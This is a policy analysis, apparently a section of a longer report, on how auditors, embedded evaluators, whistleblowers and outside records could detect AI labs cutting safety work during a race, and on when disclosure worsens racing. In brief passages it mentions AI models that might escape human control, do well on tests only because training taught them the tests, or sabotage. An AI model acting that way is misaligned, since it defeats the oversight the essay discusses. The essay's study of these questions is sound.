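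Suppose a lab overstates its testing to release a model a week early, and the early release adds 1% to that week's revenue. The lab gains $9.6 million before costs. A $1 million fine would not deter the lab even if it were certain to be caught. If regulators detect a third of false reports, the rate Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, the fine would have to exceed $29 million to deter the lab. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, about $1.5 billion for this lab, would deter it at any chance of detection above 0.6%, if the lab believed the Commission would impose that fine.

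Besides any fines, a lab caught making a false report could lose customers, face lawsuits or have to explain itself to investors. All of these depend on somebody discovering that the report is false, so the chance of detection matters whatever the law's penalties are.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

An auditor checks a company's figures against the underlying records or repeats the measurements. This fails if the company can choose an auditor who won't look hard. The best evidence on how to prevent that comes from a two-year randomised trial at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

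Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to be certified, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

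The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically ten days later.
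- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers recheck plants in the old system, whose auditors didn't expect it. This let them compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
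| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The dishonesty therefore came largely from how plants hired and paid auditors rather than from a few dishonest firms. About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts.

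The trial can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated drop in false reports shrank from 23 to 19 percentage points, which is still large.

### What the trial implies for AI labs

Labs mostly choose their own evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, AI companies have in many cases paid the organisations that review them and hired away their staff with better pay. The text the Illinois Senate passed bars a lab from tying its auditor's pay to the findings. But auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if a lab can pick a different one next year, and Gujarat's experience suggests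 that certificates and threats of a ban don't offset this incentive.

METR avoids the fee problem by relying on donations. But it still depends on labs for access, and a lab can refuse an evaluator it finds too harsh. Access can therefore give labs leverage over evaluators, much as fees gave audited firms leverage over their auditors in Gujarat.

A version of the Gujarat system for AI would have labs pay into a common fund. A regulator would assign evaluators by lot, and a second team would repeat some of their work. The Council on Foreign Relations article similarly proposes that labs finance an independent non-profit, which would pay for evaluations. Repeating a fifth of the work would catch a persistent cheat fairly quickly. If a lab falsifies ten figures and its evaluator lets them pass, the chance that the second team checks at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With two false figures,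 the chance is 36%.

In one way, labs are easier to recheck than factories. A factory's pollution changes between visits, but a saved version of a model stays the same, so two teams can run the same test on it. The factories also knew the audit dates and could run their filters on those days. A lab could behave well while evaluators are present, but this would be harder if evaluators could decide afterwards which weeks of logs to read.

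In other ways, the approach suits factories better than AI labs. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so a lottery might have only two or three to choose from. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had also cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants that filed audits. Better audits probably reduced pollution because plants feared such penalties. No US authority has comparable powers over AI labs, so better audits might tell the public more without changing what labs do.

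An outside review also happens only if someone requests it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports but had not yet used it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Evaluators who work inside the lab

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

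Evaluators embedded in a lab could see much of what an annual audit misses. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them following the decisions behind a model and speaking directly to employees. They could learn, for example, that managers had cancelled tests the morning after a rival's launch, and ask why.

Anthropic began giving METR this access in October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR had sent six people and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

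Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff for the job and they are too close to the people they assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but Anthropic's promise is voluntary, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. This seems the most serious of the three objections, because a lab would be most tempted to withdraw access during a dangerous race. Amodei partly conceded the point in his November essay, where he proposed making embedded evaluators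 a legal requirement.

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding evaluators and no standard for what they may see. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, which could greatly increase the number of qualified evaluators. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in finding that AI is safe enough to adopt. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

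### The right to say that something is missing

Evaluators with full access may still be unable to publish what they find, so the terms of publication matter as much as access. METR's terms changed within weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or block it altogether, though Anthropic did neither. For its November reviews, METR had the right to disclose redactions and say whether they affected its findings.

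This right lets readers know when an evaluator's conclusion rests on more evidence than they can see, and it lets a regulator or a court know what to ask for. Without it, if an evaluator found six pieces of evidence that a lab cut its safety work and the lab redacted five, readers would see one piece and conclude that the case was weak.

A reviewer's right to publish doesn't stop a lab from redacting too much. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Anthropic and OpenAI promised that reviewers could publish with only limited redaction. Anthropic made extensive redactions to METR's November assessment, which it said were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

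Commercial sensitivity may be a sincere reason for withholding information, but it covers most of what outsiders would need to detect a race. Anthropic lists compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. A record of when a lab moved chips from safety research to training its next model would clearly fall into that category. Evaluators could partly solve this by publishing the direction and date of a change without its size. For example, they could write that safety's share of compute fell in the two weeks after a rival's launch. They could also give the full details to a regulator.

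Even a heavily redacted review can catch misleading wording, because the evaluator has read the private version. Brinsa reports that METR did this with Anthropic's statement on its acceleration, suggesting that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

### A standards body for the industry

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a September CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared body to test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay in which Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision.

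Such a body could assign evaluators and collect the money to pay them, which would bring the industry closer to the Gujarat system. It could also make labs use the same definitions of testing time or safety staff. But the labs would probably fund it and influence its rules, and without legal powers it could not stop a member from leaving. The Council on Foreign Relations article therefore recommends that Congress authorise it and give it the power to enforce its standards.

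Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, suggested that the leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models. A rival has more reason to find faults than an auditor who hopes to be hired again, but it also has a reason to exaggerate them.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed were measurement standards, ways to tell others about failed checks, and a duty to fix what testers find. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a House proposal that would require labs to have embedded evaluators.

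### Whistleblowers

Auditors and evaluators mostly see what a lab records. Employees also hear managers' reasons for their decisions, and those reasons are the hardest part of a dangerous race to prove.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid for such information since 2011. Someone who gives it original information about a breach of securities law can receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024, the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person. But most tips lead to nothing. The SEC received almost 25,000 in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

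The payments show that insiders have helped the SEC win large cases, but not how many would have come forward without a reward. Still, a reward can offset what an employee stands to lose, which for Jacob Coxon was his unvested shares in Anthropic.

An AI lab employee can use the SEC's whistleblower programme only if the lab has broken securities law, for instance by misleading investors about its safety tests. A similar programme for AI safety laws would pay little while fines stay low. If it paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fine, as the SEC does, New York's $1 million fine would earn them $100,000 to $300,000. If it also copied the SEC's threshold, they would get nothing, because the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

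California's SB 53 protects some AI safety staff from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. Employees who sue successfully over retaliation can recover their legal fees. In the EU, the AI Office has accepted anonymous tips about breaches of the AI Act since November 2025. Neither SB 53 nor the EU channel offers a reward for reporting.

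A lab can often cut its safety effort legally, so an engineer who sees managers move chips from safety research to a new training run may have no violation to report. If the lab were required to file its compute allocation and filed a false one, the engineer could report the false filing without having to prove that the change was dangerous.

Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If only five people knew about a cancelled test, managers can guess who reported it. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline.

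### Traces that other companies hold

Outsiders can also compare a lab's figures with records that the lab doesn't control.

| Trace | What it can check | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales records | The number of chips the lab says it owns | Buying through another company, or renting |
| Electricity meters | Total chip-hours at a known site | Other users at the site, private generators, undeclared sites |
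| Cloud providers' bills | Chip-hours rented, day by day | Chips the lab owns, or a partner who pays |
| Archived job advertisements | Vacancies on safety teams | Advertising posts the lab won't fill, or hiring privately |

Auditors can check a lab's reported computing against its electricity use. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, uses 1.4 kilowatts. A data centre that uses 47,000 megawatt-hours in a fortnight has run about 33.6 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 100,000 chips running continuously. If the lab reports only 25 million chip-hours there, an auditor should ask about the missing quarter. The estimate is rough, because chips differ in efficiency and use less power when idle, so it could expose a large omission but not a discrepancy of a few percentage points.

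Cloud bills are more precise, since the provider charges for each chip-hour. But some large providers aren't independent of the labs they bill. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Google DeepMind and Meta mainly use their own companies' chips, so no outside provider bills them for most of their computing.

Outsiders can compare a lab's job advertisements with the vacancies it reports, mainly to find discrepancies to ask about. If a lab reported 20 safety vacancies in March but advertised only 6, it might be filling the others privately, or it might have stopped hiring.

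Outsiders can confirm the totals in a lab's compute ledger against records held by a chip maker, an electricity company and a cloud provider. A lab would find it hard to make false figures agree with all of these. Like spending figures, though, the records don't show what the chips were used for, so an auditor has to examine the individual jobs to confirm how the lab divided its compute.

### Are labs' claims precise enough to check?

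Outsiders can use these checks only when a lab makes a definite claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that labs seldom do. Their statements about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and no lab publishes claims that cover all the important questions. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Good results on tests of a model's behaviour are hard to interpret, because training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests.

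After three incidents involving its models, Anthropic told Representative Greg Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented what the models did. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. An auditor could confirm that the safeguards existed, but not that they would have prevented the incidents.

Cotra therefore thinks that labs and outside investigators should first produce far more concrete evidence, and that investigators should form and test hypotheses, as scientists do. She thinks they should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, for three reasons. Labs could learn enough detail from each other to copy what works. Scientists with no stake in a lab's success could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, so a lab would gain less from choosing a friendly one. Publication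 would therefore serve some of the same purpose as the rechecks in Gujarat. Cotra has an interest in this conclusion because she works at METR, which conducts such investigations, but publishing the evidence would also make METR's own mistakes easier to find.

She is largely right about claims that a model is safe, but detecting a race depends on simpler facts, many of which auditors can check now. These include when a test ended, how many chip-hours a job used, and whether a safety team asked for a delay. Auditors can compare these facts with calendars, computer logs and bills without a theory of how AI might escape control. Waiting for the science to mature would also make a race harder to detect, because outsiders need records from before it starts to recognise a change.

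An auditor can confirm that a job used 40,000 chip-hours, but deciding whether it counts as safety research takes the kind of judgment that Cotra doesn't want outsiders to accept on trust. Dean and Larsen's ledger would include published descriptions of sampled jobs, so other researchers could dispute how a job was classified.

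## When disclosure makes the race worse

Rival labs will read whatever a lab publishes for outside researchers. A lab that learns a competitor is close behind may cut its safety work to stay ahead, so a disclosure rule meant to help outsiders detect a dangerous race could intensify one. In economic models, whether disclosure or secrecy is more dangerous depends on the conditions.

### What teams know about each other

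The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues has three versions. With public information, every team knows every team's capability, and the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

Each team's capability falls at random between 0 and μ, while full precautions always cost a team 1 point. A large μ therefore means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Consider one of *n* teams with no information, all at safety level *s*. If it cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is enmity, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Gain and loss balance when

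*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and only weak teams take risks. Since the stronger team wins, the winner has taken risks only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ grows. With public information, teams know each other's capabilities, and even two very capable teams take risks if they are evenly matched. The last row is an exception, where enmity is low, skill matters little, and teams are safer with public information.

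Real labs test their own models, so the no-information column doesn't apply to them. The practical question is whether to move labs from private towards public information, and the answer varies across the table.

### Close rivals and distant ones

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two countries racing for a dangerous military technology. A country whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

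1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* is how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 2 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20.

Revealing capabilities then has two opposing effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. Rivals who learn that they are close cut safety sharply, because a small gain could decide the race. If luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so the first effect is stronger. In the paper's main illustration, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that.

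The Cold War provides an example of each effect. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its missile production without showing what it had. The US Air Force believed the country was far behind, and the United States built missiles fast. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

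Nobody has measured *m* for AI. The paper suggests it is high when a new technology improves on an existing one, which describes much of what frontier labs do. If *m* is high for AI, publishing the capabilities of unreleased models would be risky when the leading labs are close.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about firms that are trying to hold back together. They assume that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, so its rival sees that progress only after a lag. If safety knowledge advances half as fast as a firm can race, a firm that secretly races through a six-month lag gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint lasts only if the lag is short enough, though it survives any lag if the risk is high enough. They therefore think firms can benefit from letting embedded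 evaluators reveal their internal progress.

These results are compatible. Labs already racing may race harder when they learn they are close, while labs that have agreed to slow down need to know that nobody is cheating.

### A warning that also signals progress

A lab often discovers a dangerous ability because it has built a better model. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it alerted defenders and showed rivals what it could build. Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. But OpenAI has said it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

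In Ding's model, lab A has verifiable evidence that its model is dangerous and can publish a warning or stay silent. A may be "advanced", meaning that it has reached a milestone but its rival could still catch up. Lab B sees only whether A published a warning, and then keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- *q* is the share of labs with such evidence that are advanced.
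- *u* is how likely B must think it is that A is advanced before speeding up pays.
- *K*_H and *K*_L are what A loses if B speeds up, when A is advanced and when it is not.
- *b* is A's benefit from reporting, including any outside reward.
- *C* is the highest possible cost of preparing a report. The actual cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *C*.

If B speeds up after a fraction *x* of warnings, an advanced lab warns with probability (*b* − *K*_H*x*)/*C* and any other lab with probability (*b* − *K*_L*x*)/*C*. Advanced labs warn less often because they have more to lose.

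Suppose *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.5, *K*_H = 2, *K*_L = 1, *C* = 6 and *b* = 2. If B never sped up, both kinds of lab would warn equally often, 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and B would want to speed up. If B always sped up, advanced labs would never warn, and B would have nothing to chase. The outcome settles where exactly half of the warnings come from advanced labs, which leaves B indifferent. This happens when B speeds up after half of them:

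0.6 × (2 − 2 × 0.5)/6 = 0.4 × (2 − 1 × 0.5)/6 = 0.1

In general, when *q* is above *u*,

*x* = *b*/*b*†, up to a maximum of 1, where *b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L)/(*q* − *u*)

Here *b*† is 4, so raising the benefit to 3 makes B speed up after three quarters of warnings.

| Per 100 dangerous findings | *b* = 2 | *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from advanced labs | 10 | 15 |
| Warnings from other labs | 10 | 15 |
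| B's belief that a lab that warns is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Warnings after which B speeds up | 50% | 75% |
| Times B speeds up | 10 | 22.5 |

A regulator who paid labs to report would get 50% more warnings, all accurate and from the same mix of labs. But B would speed up more than twice as often, and the regulator would notice this only by watching B.

Ding assumes that nobody can fake a warning, that a warning reveals the danger but nothing directly about progress, and that dangerous findings are more common in advanced labs. Ding also assumes that B makes only one decision and would keep to its planned pace if it heard nothing. If A's lead were too large to catch, news of progress would discourage B instead. The constant 50% also depends on B having a single threshold. If rivals differ in how much they must give up to speed up, the belief rises a little with the reward, but warnings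 and speed-ups both still increase.

Reassuringly, the model also implies that voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident if nobody outside the lab rewards them. A lab that warns pays for the report and may provoke its rival. If its only benefit is a smaller chance of an accident that would also hurt the lab, it will warn only when the warning lowers that chance overall.

In Ding's numerical illustration, defenders who act on a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that speeds up adds 4. Applied to the example above, a warning lowers the risk by 1 point on average when *b* is 2 (3 − 0.5 × 4) and by nothing when *b* is 3. Ding's figures imply that a lab would gain only 0.75 from the reduced risk, so the rest of *b* is an outside reward. When *b* is 0.75, B speeds up after only 19% of warnings, and each warning lowers the risk by 2.25 points on average.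 Some outside reward still helps because it leads to more warnings, and the total risk is lowest when *b* is 1.5.

Real warnings rarely meet the condition that there be no outside reward, because publicity is itself a reward. The guarantee also covers only accidents that would hurt the lab, so it could fail if a rival sped up and mainly endangered other people.

### Warnings that rivals don't believe

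Rivals can seldom verify a warning as easily as Ding assumes. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because they fear losing their position, both can get stuck requiring so much evidence of danger that even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together.

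Selective disclosure can make the race worse. Suppose a lab runs ten tests for sabotage, finds evidence of it in two and sends its rival only those two results. The rival may suspect that the lab is exaggerating the danger to slow it down, and then distrust later evidence as well. A public register of planned tests would help, because the rival could see that eight results were missing.

The paper finds that a warning is most credible to a rival that is close to verifying the evidence for itself. That rival probably has a similar AI model, and the 2013 model predicts that such close competitors will race hardest.

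Accidents may not convince rivals to slow down either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster would do little to slow a winner-takes-all race, and could speed it up, unless it led to new liability rules or otherwise changed what the competitors stood to gain.

### What each indicator gives away

Many disclosures that would help outsiders detect a race say little about how capable a lab's models are.

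| Disclosure | What rivals learn about the lab's capability |
|---|---|
| Safety staffing, vacancies and refused requests for delay | Almost nothing |
| Testing dates and dropped tests | Little, if the lab publishes them after release |
| Safety's share of compute | Little, unless they also know the lab's total |
| Planned training and release dates | When to expect the next model |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Some of what the model can do |
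| Loss curves and index scores for unreleased models | How close the lab is to them |
| Research speed-ups from AI | How fast the lab may advance next |

In the race models, disclosing loss curves and research speed-ups creates the danger most directly, because it lets labs see how close they are to each other or soon will be. Details of how a lab achieved a speed-up could also help others copy it, which was Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's assessment.

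Disclosures about safety effort carry a different risk, because rivals can react to a lab's conduct as well as its progress. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players tended to respond to an Unsafe move with one of their own. A lab that reads that a competitor has dropped tests may drop some of its own, and could cite a clause in its safety framework that lets it adjust to what rivals do.

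But players also became more likely to switch to Safe after an opponent had played Safe. In the reference case of the researchers' evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread, always playing Unsafe does best when the maximum risk of a setback is 10%. At 90%, the best strategy is to start Safe and then respond to the opponent's last move. Publishing safety records could therefore spread restraint if labs believe they would suffer from an accident themselves.

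### Choosing who sees the figures, and when

A lab could send dangerous findings to defenders through a *confidential report to the government*. The table extends the example with *b* = 2. It assumes that confidential reports never leak. It also assumes that they reach fewer defenders and so lower the risk by 2 points instead of 3, as in Ding's illustration.

| Rule | Reports per 100 dangerous findings | Times B speeds up | Average change in accident risk per finding |
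|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | 20 | 10 | −0.2 points |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | 30 | 3 | −0.7 points |
| Compulsory and public | 100 | 100 | +1 point |
| Compulsory and confidential | 100 | 0 | −2 points |

Compulsory publication does worst because advanced labs can no longer stay silent. B then knows that 60% of the labs reporting are advanced, which is above its threshold, so it always speeds up. With different numbers the ranking could change, and labs might search less hard for dangers they had to report. Still, the example is a good argument against forcing labs to publish every dangerous finding immediately.

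Keeping disclosures confidential prevents outsiders from checking them, and an official who learns of a dangerous race may do nothing about it. Confidentiality also deprives rival labs of the reassurance they need to hold back together. An evaluator could provide some of that reassurance by telling each lab only whether the others had kept to an agreed limit.

Delaying the publication of capability figures makes them less useful to competitors, but it also delays any warning of a race. If labs publish six months late, a cut in testing could affect several releases before anyone outside notices. A regulator could receive the figures immediately and publish them later, which would preserve the early warning if it had enough staff to read them in time.

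Reporting a range keeps the exact value private, but it can also hide important changes. A lab that reports safety's share of compute in bands of five percentage points could cut that share from 9% to 6% and stay in the 5–10% band, while a trivial fall from 5.1% to 4.9% would move it into a lower band.

Industry totals hide individual labs' figures only if enough labs are included. If two labs report a combined figure, each can subtract its own and learn the other's exactly. With five labs, it is harder to work out any one lab's figure, but also harder to detect a race. Suppose each lab uses 10 units of compute for safety and one cuts that by half. The total falls from 50 to 45, just as it would if every lab had cut a tenth.

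With *simultaneous publication*, labs file sealed figures and a regulator opens them all on the same day. No lab has to fear being the only one to disclose, because each receives the same information from its rivals. Nor can a lab adjust its figures after seeing the others. The danger in the 2013 model remains, because all the labs would still learn how close they were. Simultaneous publication is therefore better suited to records of testing than to loss curves.

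### When labs share plans directly

Labs could also exchange information without involving a regulator, but competition law limits what they can safely tell each other. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint doesn't allege that the safety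 concerns are fake. No court has decided whether the companies made an agreement or, if they did, whether it was illegal.

A sincere safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Others on the panel think existing law can accommodate genuine safety cooperation. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as letters assessing specific plans. According to Just Security, such letters often take months, which is too slow when labs need to respond to an urgent danger.

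Congress has considered exemptions. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed one in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It would protect companies that exchange information about AI security risks in good faith or, in some cases, coordinate delays to reduce those risks. In July, he and three other members of Congress introduced a bill to let labs share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

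The labs' broader request, for an antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, has met strong opposition. Law360 reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could also spare labs the cost of competing. But Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify.

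The legal risk depends on what labs share and with whom. If two labs tell each other their planned release dates, each can slow down or speed up in response, and a court could treat the exchange as an agreement not to compete. A lab that files the same dates with a regulator because the law requires it faces much less risk, as long as the regulator doesn't pass them on. Records of tests that a lab dropped before its last release are less sensitive still, because competitors can't learn from them when its next model will arrive.
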